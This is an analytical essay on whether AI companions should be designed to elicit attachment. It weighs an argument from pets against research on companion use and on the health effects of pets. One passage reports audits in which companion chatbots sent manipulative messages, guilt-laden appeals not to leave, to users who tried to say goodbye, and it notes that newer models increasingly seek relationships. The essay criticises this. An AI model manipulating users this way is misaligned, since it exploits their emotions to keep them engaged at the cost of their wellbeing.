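# Should AI companions be designed to elicit attachment? The evidence from bonds with pets

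## The question and the argument from pets

An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for an ongoing emotional relationship rather than for tasks. Two of the best-known systems built for this purpose are Replika, where each user shapes their own friend or partner, and Character.AI, where users talk with many invented characters. People also form such relationships with general assistants like ChatGPT. The makers of these systems can make users more or less likely to become attached, and the question here is whether they should try to elicit attachment. One defence of trying is based on pets. Many people love a dog or a cat and believe they are happier and healthier for it. If a bond with an animal that cannot talk is good for people, the argument goes, a bond with a machine that can talk may be too.

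### What counts as a companion, and how many people have one

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes companions from assistants because companions respond with empathy rather than neutrally, have no particular task, and are intended by their makers to support a long-term bond. The same paper reports that XiaoIce, a Chinese system, has more than 660 million users, Character.AI has 28 million active users and Replika has 2.5 million. Such totals are hard to compare. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, put Replika at over 30 million users by August 2024, presumably because that figure includes everyone who signed up, while the lower one includes only people who still log in.

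Sorting by product also overlooks much of how people use these systems. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general tool, as an emotional confidant. The researchers concluded that companion and assistant are two ends of a spectrum, so the definition above includes use as well as design.

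*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had, 68% used general assistants and only 5% used a system made for companionship.

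American figures on AI companionship differ because the surveys ask about different uses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew Research Center's breakdown of the results, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), reports that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a language model for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Only a fifth of this group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4%.

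Use of AI companions is higher among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher cited in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain and found that nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% in any age group felt an emotional bond with one, and designing for attachment means trying to raise that share.

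### Attachment that happens and attachment that someone aims at

Some people become attached to AI systems that nobody designed for attachment. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had grown out of ordinary use, such as work on a project, and in 6.5% the person had gone looking for a companion. Most posts fell into neither group. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika's users have their own forum, so the comparison overstates ChatGPT's lead over Replika.

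Other systems have features that serve the aim directly. Kirk and colleagues use the term relationship-seeking for AI behaviour of this kind. Under it they group humanlike cues (personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things) and actions that build a relationship (gradual self-disclosure, signs of personal investment in the user). Adding what companion apps offer beyond the conversation itself, the main features are these:

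- persistent memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones and so gives the user and the system something like a shared past;
- a stable persona, with a name, an avatar and a manner of its own, and in Replika a relationship type (friend, romantic partner) that the user picks;
- simulated emotion, meaning text that expresses delight, hurt or longing;
- self-disclosure, in which the system offers invented confidences that grow more intimate with time;
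- constant availability, at any hour and for as long as the user likes;
- appeals not to leave, which appear when the user tries to say goodbye.

The last of these is common. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which produced manipulative messages when users were leaving. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user by the wrist. In a test on a general sample of people, such messages kept them talking longer.

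A company may build an AI system that elicits attachment without having decided to. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale and found that scores rose by almost a point a year. They suspect that companies train models on what people approve of in short exchanges, and that people approve of warmth. Lack of intent is a fair excuse at first, but it is a much weaker one once the company has measured the effect and left it in place. At that point, it makes more sense to judge the product's features than its stated purpose.

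### What psychologists mean by attachment

In its technical sense, attachment comes from the work of the British psychiatrist John Bowlby. He proposed that infants must form a strong bond with a primary caregiver to survive, and that separation triggers a system of behaviour that serves to restore closeness to that particular person. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist, designed a laboratory procedure based on this idea, the strange situation test. *Using machine learning to track dogs’ exploratory behaviour* describes a sequence in which a caregiver brings an infant into an unfamiliar room, and a stranger comes in and offers a toy. The caregiver leaves for up to three minutes and returns. Later the infant spends three minutes alone before the stranger comes back, followed by the caregiver. Infants typically explore and play less, and show more distress, when the caregiver is absent.

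*The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs* follows Bowlby and Ainsworth in using four behaviours to distinguish attachment from other kinds of affection. Since Bowlby and Ainsworth's work, researchers have looked for these behaviours in adults, in people's bonds with their pets, and recently in users of AI companions.

Proximity maintenance means staying near the attachment figure and resisting separation from it. An owner who hurries home to the cat and lets it sleep on the bed is doing this. Some of the 14 Replika users in an interview study that De Freitas cites were plausibly doing it too. They talked with the app every day, kept it open while they worked or made it part of their bedtime routine.

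Separation distress is the sadness or longing people feel when they lose access to an attachment figure. Owners feel it when a pet goes missing or dies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a case involving AI companions. When Character.AI went down one day in June, posts on its Reddit forum rose more than thirtyfold from the usual rate of about 33 an hour, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

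A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort when upset. *Influence of Owners' Attachment Style and Personality* cites research in which owners turned to their dogs for relief from stress more than to family or friends, but not more than to romantic partners. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 51% of AI companion users agreed that talking to AI helped them feel better when stressed or upset.

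A secure base gives a person the confidence to do other things. A dog is a secure base for an owner who will walk through a strange town because the dog is with them. The nearest AI equivalent is rehearsing a hard conversation with an AI companion and then having it. In a survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction.

De Freitas concludes that users of AI companions show all four markers, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. The case that people are attached to AI companions in the full sense is therefore weakest on the part of the system that Ainsworth thought most important. Researchers are more confident about pets, and *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* reports evidence of proximity, comfort seeking, separation distress, safe haven and secure base.

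The strength of an attachment is different from its style. Strength is how intense the bond is, while style is its quality. A secure person trusts that the other will respond to their needs, an anxious person fears that the other will not, and an avoidant person keeps a distance. Somebody who cannot leave the house for worry about the dog may have a very strong attachment that is not at all secure. Pet research has often measured only strength. *Exploring the connection between pet attachment and owner mental health* cites a review of 40 studies on attachment and depression, of which only seven fitted psychological attachment theory.

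The other distinction is between attachment and the caregiving system, the motivation to protect and comfort another who seems to be in need. People seek out a pet when they are upset because of attachment, and get up at night to comfort an upset pet because of caregiving. Owners switch easily between receiving comfort and giving it. Pets' appeal may come partly from the infantile looks and behaviour that dogs and cats keep for life, and *Pet Face* notes that breeders have exaggerated these traits in some breeds, often at the animals' expense. People have therefore engineered pets as well as AI companions, so love of pets can't simply be called natural in contrast to love of AI companions. De Freitas argues that an AI companion's appeals not to leave exploit the caregiving system, because a user who closes the app seems to abandon someone in distress as well as giving up a source of comfort.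 A dog whining at the door has a similar effect, though nobody designed the whine to make its owner stay longer.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument from pets runs as follows.

1. Pets benefit the people who live with them.
2. Stronger bonds with pets bring more benefit.
3. AI companions resemble pets in the respects that matter.
4. The costs of attachment to an AI companion, in dependency and in grief, are acceptable.
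5. The people concerned can consent to the relationship and to its risks.

Therefore companies are justified in designing AI companions to elicit attachment.

The benefit of pets is a reason to let people keep them and perhaps, if the resemblance holds, to let companies sell AI companions, but it is not a reason to make either bond more intense. The argument for doing that also requires that making a person more attached leaves that person better off. A correlation between attachment and happiness among pet owners would not be enough to establish this.

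Judging the resemblance claim requires knowing what pets do for people, because the similarities that matter are the ones that produce the benefit. If dog owners do well because the dog gets them out walking, an AI companion won't provide that benefit, however affectionate it is. It may provide a fair amount of the benefit if owners do well because something greets them warmly and never judges them. Researchers still dispute the pet effect, the hypothesis that living with a pet improves health or well-being at all.

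Possible harms and the need for consent limit the argument even if its earlier premises are true. Dependency here means a continued or growing desire for something that no longer gives matching pleasure or benefit, and even a strong bond can do more harm than good. Consent is hardest to assume among teenagers and lonely people, who commonly use companions. The premises could also hold for an adult using a companion with a good memory but fail for a fifteen-year-old using one that pleads.

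### What different kinds of study can show

Much of the disagreement about pets and AI companions comes from treating a correlation, which shows only that two things go together, as evidence that one causes the other. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. As Gault reports, Gallup warned that loneliness might lead people to AI, that AI might affect their social lives, or that something else might explain both. Comparisons of pet owners with other people have the same problem. If owners are healthier, it may be because healthy people are more willing to get a dog. This is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differ because of who joined them. Statisticians can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as income and age.

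A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned 2,028 adults to have short conversations with one of them every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else, so when people with the warmer versions reported more sadness at the end of conversations, the warmth was the likely cause. But the trial lasted only a month, and comparing warm with cold AI does not show how either compares with no AI at all.

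In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances at a time those people did not choose. De Freitas describes two: Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Researchers compared what users wrote on Reddit before and after. Because the companies chose the timing, a sudden jump in expressions of grief is hard to attribute to the users' own moods. It could still reflect some other event in the same week, or an influx of unhappy people to the forum. These comparisons are also evidence about losing a companion or having one altered, not about whether having one was good for the person.

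Researchers cannot assign dogs to people at random and follow up ten years later, and people who would accept a dog on those terms are not typical. Most of the evidence that pets are good for people therefore comes from comparing people who chose to have a pet with people who did not.

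## Whether pets make people healthier or happier

Researchers still disagree about whether pets generally benefit the people who live with them, though few owners doubt it. They have been testing this first premise for more than forty years, on outcomes ranging from death to momentary cheerfulness.

### Survival after heart disease

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 92 heart patients, *Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge* (Friedmann, Katcher and colleagues, 1980). The researchers wanted to know whether isolation shortened people's lives after a heart attack or an episode of angina. They interviewed patients at a university hospital between 1975 and 1977, and asked about pets as one item in a long questionnaire. A year after admission, 11 of the 39 patients without pets had died (28%), compared with 3 of the 53 with pets (6%).

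Very sick people may be less able to keep a pet, so Friedmann and colleagues scored the severity of each patient's heart disease and found that owners and non-owners hardly differed. To check whether dog walking explained the result, they also excluded dog owners and found that none of the ten people with other kinds of pet had died. They called the difference from non-owners significant at the 5% level, but an exact test on their counts gives a one-sided probability of about 0.058, just above that threshold.

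The severity of the disease explained 21% of the variation in survival, and pet ownership added another 2.5 percentage points. Two psychologists, Wright and Moore, argued in *Comments on "Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge"* (1982) that even this overstated the effect of pets. They pointed to a fuller equation in the original paper, in which pet ownership carried the least weight of eight predictors, including age, anger, self-support and moving to a different kind of area. They concluded that the apparent benefit came from social differences between people with pets and people without. Friedmann and Katcher replied that pets did have an independent effect, but agreed that the popular press had exaggerated it.

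The result also fitted badly with the study's underlying idea that company protects heart patients, because married and sociable patients did not live longer. Friedmann and colleagues offered several other explanations, including that pets are good company because they are silent. Talking to people raises blood pressure, and an animal gives affection without conversation. They had no data on this, but if they were right, the benefit may not extend to an AI companion that does little except talk.

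*Pet ownership, social support, and one-year survival after acute myocardial infarction* (Friedmann and Thomas, 1995) revisited Friedmann's earlier question with a larger group, drawn from a trial of treatment for irregular heartbeat after a heart attack. Of the 369 people with one-year results, 20 died. One of the 87 dog owners died (1%), compared with 19 of the 282 people without a dog (7%). The dog owners were about as ill as everyone else at the start, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the paper, and the analysis took account of social support, anxiety, depression and other psychological factors. But if dog owners had died at the same rate as the others, about six would have died instead of one, so the finding depends on a difference of about five deaths. For pets of any kind, the difference was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.085). This suggests the 25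 patients who had only other animals gained little, which weakens the earlier argument against dog walking as the explanation.

Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Survival following an acute coronary syndrome*, later found the opposite. They followed 424 patients for a year after admission for a heart attack or unstable angina. Pet owners had a higher combined rate of cardiac death and readmission, even after adjustment for the main medical and psychosocial differences, and the excess was clearest among cat owners. Big Think puts the rates at 22% for owners and 14% for non-owners. That page garbles the 1980 figures, so its numbers need some caution, but they are roughly in line with an article by the psychologist Hal Herzog, reposted by Earth in Transition, which puts the owners' adjusted risk at about double.

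Readmission is a less reliable measure of health than death, because it depends partly on who goes back to the hospital and how readily doctors admit them. This study is not strong enough evidence to justify giving up a cat. But chance and unmeasured differences between patients could explain why cats looked dangerous in a sample of 424, and they could also explain why dogs looked protective in a sample of 369.

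### Dogs and length of life

The most quoted figure in the field is that dog owners were 24% less likely to die than people without dogs over an average of ten years. This figure comes from a large sample. *Dog Ownership and Survival* (Kramer, Mehmood and Suen, 2019) pooled ten studies with 3.8 million people and about 530,000 deaths and other recorded events.

A very large sample makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't correct for confounders, which are factors that affect both who gets a dog and who dies. Kramer herself said in Neuroscience News' *Dog ownership associated with longer life* that the analyses did not account for confounders such as better fitness or a healthier lifestyle. Other researchers have criticised the meta-analysis for the same reason.

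Age alone could produce a gap of this size. In a Swiss survey discussed below, people with pets or regular animal contact were on average about four years younger than other people. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so a group four years younger would have a death rate about 29% lower even if dogs had no effect. This is a rough calculation, not a reanalysis of the ten studies, but it is a good reason to put little weight on an unadjusted figure of 24%.

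Studies that adjust for other differences between owners and non-owners have had mixed results. A 2018 analysis of six English cohorts found no link between living with a dog and death from any cause. *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, which followed 15,735 Australians for four years, found that dog owners had 23% lower odds of dying (uncertainty range 1% to 41% lower) after adjustment for many social, physical and psychological factors. Owning cats, birds or fish made no clear difference. AI companions don't require physical activity, which explained part of the dog owners' advantage.

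The evidence is a little more favorable to dogs among people who are already ill. *Pet Ownership and the Risk of Arterial Hypertension and Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2022 review, cites an 18% lower risk of death among dog owners who had survived a stroke and a 21% lower risk among those who had survived a heart attack. It found no published evidence that pets change the risk of having a stroke or heart attack. Someone who can still manage a dog after a stroke may well be healthier than someone who cannot, so selection is a serious concern here too.

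Randomly assigning pets is one way to avoid selection effects. In 2001, Allen and colleagues did this with stockbrokers who had a history of high blood pressure, assigning some to adopt a pet and the rest to go without. McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt (2025), in *Furry Friends*, report that the adopters later had lower blood pressure under stress than the others. This is the best evidence that getting a pet can cause a bodily change. But it concerns only one response, in people of one occupation who were willing to let chance decide whether they got an animal, and a smaller rise in blood pressure does not establish that they would live longer. *Pet ownership and risk factors for cardiovascular disease* found no cardiovascular benefit from having a pet among ordinary Australians. Owners in that study had higher diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings), probably because of their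 other risk factors.

### Herzog's doubts and the favourable reading

Herzog, the field's most persistent sceptic, argued in *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being* (Herzog, 2011) that a general pet effect on mental and physical health was "not a fact but an unsubstantiated hypothesis". He accepts that some studies found benefits and that particular people may gain a lot from particular animals. But other studies found owners no healthier or happier than non-owners, and some found them worse off, so he concludes that the evidence does not establish a general benefit.

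Despite the mixed results, McConnell and colleagues judge that the evidence as a whole favours pets. Much of their case rests on experiments. In one, pet owners wrote for five minutes about a time someone had rejected them. They then wrote about their favourite pet, wrote about their best friend, or drew a map of the area. Those who drew the map had lower self-esteem and less sense of belonging at the end than at the start, while those who wrote about a pet or a friend did not. In another study, visitors to an animal shelter who adopted a dog or cat were less depressed two months later.

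The writing experiment randomly assigned people to topics, so thinking about a pet probably made the memory of rejection less painful. But the effect covers only a few minutes, and every participant already had a pet, so the experiment cannot show that having one made them better off. The shelter study is more relevant to whether pets make people healthier or happier, but people who go to a shelter already want an animal, so their improvement is weak evidence about anyone else.

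The review also misreports the 1995 death rates as 1% for pet owners and 7% for people without pets. Those are the rates for people with and without dogs. The comparison for pets in general was not statistically significant.

Herzog and McConnell's group are partly arguing about different things. A pet can cheer its owner up on a bad evening without detectably changing the owner's life satisfaction, because it also needs trips to the vet and wakes its owner early. Either kind of benefit could support the argument from pets, but a company that claims its AI companion improves lives needs evidence of a lasting benefit.

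### What changes when people get a pet

Comparing people before and after they get a pet is a better test than comparing owners with non-owners, and a natural experiment is better still. In 2020 the Australian state of Victoria changed its law so that tenants could keep a pet unless the landlord had a valid reason to refuse. Ananyev, Botha and colleagues (2026) used the reform to study 495 renters who had no pet in 2018, of whom 39% had one by 2022. They found no convincing evidence of an effect on loneliness, life satisfaction, mental health or general health, according to PETBOOK's *Do Pets Make People Happier?* (2026).

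The obvious method would be to compare the renters who got a pet with those who did not, but that brings selection straight back in. Ananyev and colleagues looked at the whole group instead, and asked what would have happened to it without any pets. The core of the calculation is one line:

effect on people who got a pet = (observed change in the group − assumed change without pets) ÷ share who got a pet

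Suppose the group's average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.04 points between 2018 and 2022. (All the numbers here are invented except the 495 renters and the 39%.) If it would have stayed level without pets, the effect is −0.04 ÷ 0.39, or about −0.10 points per person who got one. The division is needed because only 39% of the group got a pet, so a one-point change in each of them would move the group's average by 0.39 points. If satisfaction would have fallen by 0.20 points without pets, the effect is (−0.04 + 0.20) ÷ 0.39, or about 0.41 points, a respectable benefit.

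The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If individual changes in satisfaction have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average change among 495 people is uncertain by about 0.13 points either way. Dividing by 0.39 increases this to about 0.34 points.

| Assumed change without pets | Estimated effect of a pet | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | −0.36 | −0.70 to −0.02 |
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.24 |
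| −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.49 |
| −0.20 | 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

In this example, claiming a statistically significant benefit means assuming that satisfaction would have fallen by more than 0.17 points without pets, about four times as much as it did. In the real data, the assumed decline would have to be between two and almost ten times the observed one, which PETBOOK calls unrealistic.

It may be, but the years in question included the pandemic, when it is harder than usual to guess how people would have felt otherwise. The method makes that guess explicit but still depends on it. The researchers also knew only that a household had a pet in 2022, not when it had arrived or who looked after it, so they could have missed a rise in happiness that faded after the first months. The result is good evidence against a large average gain, but a sample of this size could easily miss a benefit of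 a fifth of a point.

In the British study *The value of pets*, Gmeiner and Gschwandtner (2025) estimate that a pet raises life satisfaction by 3 to 4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, a gain worth up to £70,000 a year. They used what economists call an instrument, something that goes along with having a pet but affects life satisfaction only through pet ownership. Their instrument was whether neighbours ask a person to keep an eye on their property while they are away.

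Much as in the Victorian calculation, the estimated effect of having a pet is the difference in satisfaction between people whose neighbours ask and people whose neighbours don't, divided by the difference in their rates of pet ownership. If people whose neighbours ask are 0.35 points more satisfied and 10 percentage points more likely to have a pet (again, invented numbers), the estimate is 0.35 ÷ 0.10, or 3.5 points. But this assumes that pets account for the entire difference in satisfaction. If having a pet really raised satisfaction by half a point, pets would account for only 0.05 of the 0.35 points, and the other 0.30 would come from other differences between the two groups.

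People whose neighbours trust them with the house key probably get on with others, like where they live and have lived there for a while, any of which might make them happier. Gmeiner and Gschwandtner control for existing relations with neighbours, and their data also covered personality. But the controls would have to be almost perfect, because dividing by 0.10 makes any leftover difference ten times larger. Having a pet could also lead to being trusted with the key, since someone who asks a neighbour to feed the cat will be asked to return the favour.

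The size of the estimate is itself a reason to doubt it. According to Pet Life's *Scientific Proof That Pets Can Make You Happy*, average life satisfaction in the sample was 5.24. The scale stops at 7, but a person at the average who gained 3 to 4 points would score between 8.24 and 9.24. Similarly, owners at the average would score between 1.24 and 2.24 without their pets, close to the lowest possible score. Strictly, an estimate of this kind applies only to people whose pet ownership varies with the instrument, and they may be unusual. Even so, nobody can gain 3 points on this scale without starting at 4 or below. The instrument cannot support the estimate or the £70,000 figure based on it.

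In *Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being*, Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues (2025) used a pandemic survey that questioned 2,783 Hungarian adults three times between March and October 2020. The invitation did not mention pets, so the survey did not particularly attract pet lovers. During those months, 65 households got a pet. Overall, the well-being of people in these households did not change compared with that of people without pets. Their cheerfulness rose between the last survey before the pet arrived and the first one after, but the researchers concluded that this improvement lasted no more than one to four months. People in households that got a dog were later less calm, less active and less cheerful.

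This fits the idea that the novelty of a pet wears off while the chores remain, but the evidence comes from very few people. Only 20 of the households had their pet by the second survey, and four of those pets were dogs. The other households got theirs later, before the final survey, so the study could not show whether any effect faded for them. The estimated rise in cheerfulness, about two standard deviations, is too large to take at face value. Most of the declines also became uncertain when the researchers re-estimated them by repeatedly resampling their data. Of the people whose households acquired a pet, 88% lived with others, so some respondents may not have wanted the pet.

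Small studies can also show benefits from pets. *Companion dog acquisition and mental well-being* (Powell et al., 2019) followed 71 people for eight months: 17 who got a dog, 29 who wanted one but agreed to wait, and 25 who had no plans to get one. Among the new owners, loneliness fell by about 8 points on a 60-point scale within three months and was still 7 points lower at eight months. This comparison is better than most because the people who waited also wanted a dog. But the groups were not randomly assigned, and with 17 new owners, the true fall at three months could have been anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 16.

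### Owners compared with other people, and with themselves

*Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (Marti, Hediger and colleagues, 2026) compares pet owners with other people in one of the better samples for this purpose, 2,328 adults from a representative Swiss survey in 2021. After adjustment for age, income, household and other circumstances, pet owners did not differ from other people in loneliness, life satisfaction, psychological well-being, visits to the doctor or help from others. They rated their health slightly worse, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and smoked slightly more. The estimated difference in loneliness was −0.01 points on a five-point scale, with an uncertainty of only about a tenth of a point either way, so the survey could have detected a moderate difference.

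The measures were crude, however. Marti and colleagues used a single question for each outcome, and they assessed life satisfaction by how far people felt that their actions were meaningless. Their analysis of health also held loneliness and well-being constant. If pets improve health by making people less lonely, that adjustment would hide the improvement.

Surveys could also miss a real benefit if lonely people get pets and the pets bring them up to the average. Owners would then look no different from others, even though the pets had helped them a lot. The University of Lucerne's *Pets do not automatically make people happier or healthier*, a statement about the Swiss study, raises the possibility that people who are ill or lonely get pets for comfort. Mokos and colleagues looked for this pattern in Hungary. People about to get a dog were no unhappier than people without pets. Those about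 to get an animal other than a dog or cat were sadder and less active in the first survey, but there were only seven of them. This explanation remains possible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

Researchers can avoid comparing owners with non-owners by comparing the same owners at different moments. Peeters, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Human-animal interaction*, sent 188 Dutch and Belgian dog and cat owners ten prompts a day for five days. At each prompt, the owners rated their mood, how stressful things were and, if the animal was there, how much they were interacting with it. Their mood was better when they were interacting more, and this was equally true for dogs and cats.

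The differences were tiny. On seven-point scales, each extra point of interaction was associated with 0.06 points more positive mood and 0.02 points less negative mood. The difference in positive mood between no interaction and the maximum would be 0.36 points. Owners answered about a third of the prompts, so the data leave out times when they ignored their phones while playing with the dog. It is also unclear whether interaction improves mood, since people may play with the dog because they are already in a good mood.

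Peeters and colleagues also tested stress buffering, the popular theory that pets help by reducing the effect of bad events. Owners' positive mood fell by about 0.41 points for each step on a three-step scale of unpleasantness, and the fall was no smaller when they were interacting with their pets. Among cat owners, negative mood rose more steeply with unpleasant events when they were interacting more with the cat, perhaps because people seek out the cat when they are most upset. The analysis covered only moments when the pet was present, so its presence alone might still help.

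This doesn't contradict the stockbroker trial, which measured blood pressure and not mood. But it weakens a common explanation of why pets are good for people. An AI companion could plausibly lift people's mood slightly during friendly contact too. Protection against the effects of hard times would be a better reason to want one, but the evidence that pets provide it is much weaker.

### Why the results conflict

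The findings conflict partly because pet owners differ from other people. In a survey of 42,044 Californians, Saunders, Parast and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners*, found differences in age, gender, ethnicity, income and living arrangements. In the Australian mortality study, pet owners were younger and better off than other people, more often owned their home, and had less heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure, but they had more anxiety and depression. A comparison that ignored these differences could make pets look good for the heart and bad for the mind, even if pets had no effect on either. Researchers who adjust for different characteristics can reach different answers from the same population.

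The two American heart studies recorded only 14 and 20 deaths, and Powell and colleagues studied only 17 new dog owners. With so few deaths or participants, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results will tend to exaggerate the effect even if every researcher is scrupulous. If journals also prefer positive results (publication bias), readers see the exaggerated results and miss the studies that found nothing.

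It is hard to say how much publication bias there is in pet research. Megan Mueller, who studies human-animal interaction at Tufts University, says in Undark's *The Fuzzy Science on Whether Fido Is Actually Good for You* (2024) that the field has published many unexpected findings. The bias in news coverage is easier to see. Herzog complained to Dawn that the study in which heart patients with pets did worse got no media coverage, while stories about the healing power of pets are everywhere.

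The pet industry has helped spread those stories and has paid for much of the research. Mars, which makes pet food, funded some of the earliest work, including that of the animal behaviour researcher James Serpell, whose 1991 paper reported fewer minor health problems among new owners. In 2008 Mars formed a partnership with the US National Institutes of Health, in which the company contributed $250,000 in the first year and the government $1.75 million. Pet businesses launched the Human Animal Bond Research Institute (HABRI) in 2010, and it has since spent more than $3 million on research. Its founding director, Steven Feldman, told a conference of pet bloggers in 2014 that "we're going to use science to prove it", meaning that animals make the world better. A HABRI infographic includes the 24% reduction in deaths. The research foundation of Agria, a Swedish pet insurer, helped fund a study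 of dog owners' survival after heart attacks and strokes (Medical Xpress, 2019).

None of this shows that anyone distorted the results. Mueller and Kerri Rodriguez, who directs a human-animal bond laboratory at the University of Arizona, told Undark that they had never felt pressure to produce a particular finding. Even Herzog thinks the industry has mostly paid for decent studies, and some of those found little benefit. Industry funding is more likely to influence what gets studied, which could leave far more evidence about the benefits of pets than about the harms, even if each study is honest. Serpell said that companies do not want attention on harms such as dog bites, and that a researcher whose results displease a sponsor probably won't get money the next time.

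Researchers also mean different things by "benefit". They have measured deaths, hospital readmissions, blood pressure, loneliness over months and mood over minutes, and a dog need not affect all of these in the same way. Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Mokos and colleagues used nine measures of well-being. If nine independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 37%. Their measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but they also tested several species and several statistical models, and with that many results a few will look significant by chance.

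Reviewers have not settled whether pets make people healthier or happier since Herzog wrote. *Social and biological pathways linking relationships with companion animals to human well-being* (2026) cites systematic reviews that found insufficient evidence on loneliness and a mix of positive, negative and null results on mental health.

Owners are much less divided. In a 2021 HABRI survey, nearly nine in ten said their pets benefit their mental health, and Feldman thinks they "might be on to something". Perhaps questionnaires don't capture the benefit they have in mind, or perhaps owners remember the greeting at the door and overlook the vet's bills. Mokos and colleagues note that during the pandemic people often felt that their pets were helping, even when measures of their well-being showed no benefit. Herzog said his cat Tilly had certainly improved the quality of his life, though not his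 health. At present, the evidence for the first premise shows roughly that many people love living with an animal and feel a little better in its company. It has not shown that getting one makes people in general healthier or happier. A company that points to pets in defence of an AI companion therefore can't cite a proven health benefit, and it needs to measure whether its product is good for users rather than rely on their belief that it is.

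## Whether a stronger bond with a pet brings more benefit

Comparisons of pet owners with other people group owners who barely notice their pets with owners who are devoted to them. If only devoted owners benefit, that could explain why having a pet makes so little difference on average. Of the five premises, this one bears most directly on design, because a company can't choose how lonely its users are but has a lot of control over how strong a bond its product encourages. Researchers have looked for an extra benefit from stronger bonds in more than a hundred studies. Most of the studies did not find one, and stronger bonds were associated with worse mental health more often than with better.

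### How researchers measure the bond

Researchers usually measure attachment to pets with the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale. Lund, Corr and colleagues (2025), in *The development of a brief version of the Lexington Attachment to Pets*, counted 175 papers that used it. Owners rate their agreement with 23 statements, such as that they and their pet are very close, from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 69. The total reflects the strength of attachment, but also other things. Eleven statements cover general attachment, seven cover "people substitution" (how far the pet takes the place of people), and five cover animal rights and welfare. An owner who strongly supports animal rights will therefore score higher than an equally attached owner who doesn't.

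The Pet Attachment Questionnaire measures attachment style with 26 statements, half about anxiety and half about avoidance, which owners rate from 1 to 7. An anxious owner agrees that it is frustrating if the pet isn't available when needed, and an avoidant owner agrees that they would rather not get too close to the pet. An owner who scores low on both has a secure attachment.

Northrope, Ruby and Howell (2024), in *How Attachment to Dogs and to Other Humans Relate to Mental Health*, gave both questionnaires to 607 dog owners in 36 countries. Attachment strength correlated at −0.54 with avoidance and 0.37 with anxiety, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Owners with stronger bonds tended to keep less distance from their dogs but worry more about them.

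### What 116 studies found

Northrope, Shnookal and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Attachment to Pets and Mental Health and Wellbeing*, reviewed 116 studies published between 1983 and 2024. Most of them measured strength, with these results:

| Mental health of owners with stronger attachment | Studies |
|---|---|
| Better on every outcome | 15 |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 10 |
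| No difference on any outcome | 33 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 24 |
| Worse on every outcome | 22 |
| Better on some outcomes, worse on others | 2 |

These numbers come from the review's table of studies because its text is inconsistent. The text gives the number of studies that found no relationship as 33 in two places and 36 in another, and the table lists 33. The text also gives 22 studies with partly worse results, while the table lists 24. The table contains 115 different studies, not 116, and some groups of people seem to appear in it twice, since two papers each report on 77 children and two each report on 3,329 South Africans. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding that more studies linked stronger attachment to something worse (48) than to something better (27).

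Of the 25 studies whose only significant results were favourable, 17 measured well-being, quality of life or happiness. Studies of symptoms such as depression and anxiety more often found that strongly attached owners were worse off. Perhaps a pet can make life more enjoyable without doing much to relieve an illness. In one of the two studies with both favourable and unfavourable results, more attached owners reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness, but also more positive emotion, possibly because some people feel everything more strongly, including love for a pet.

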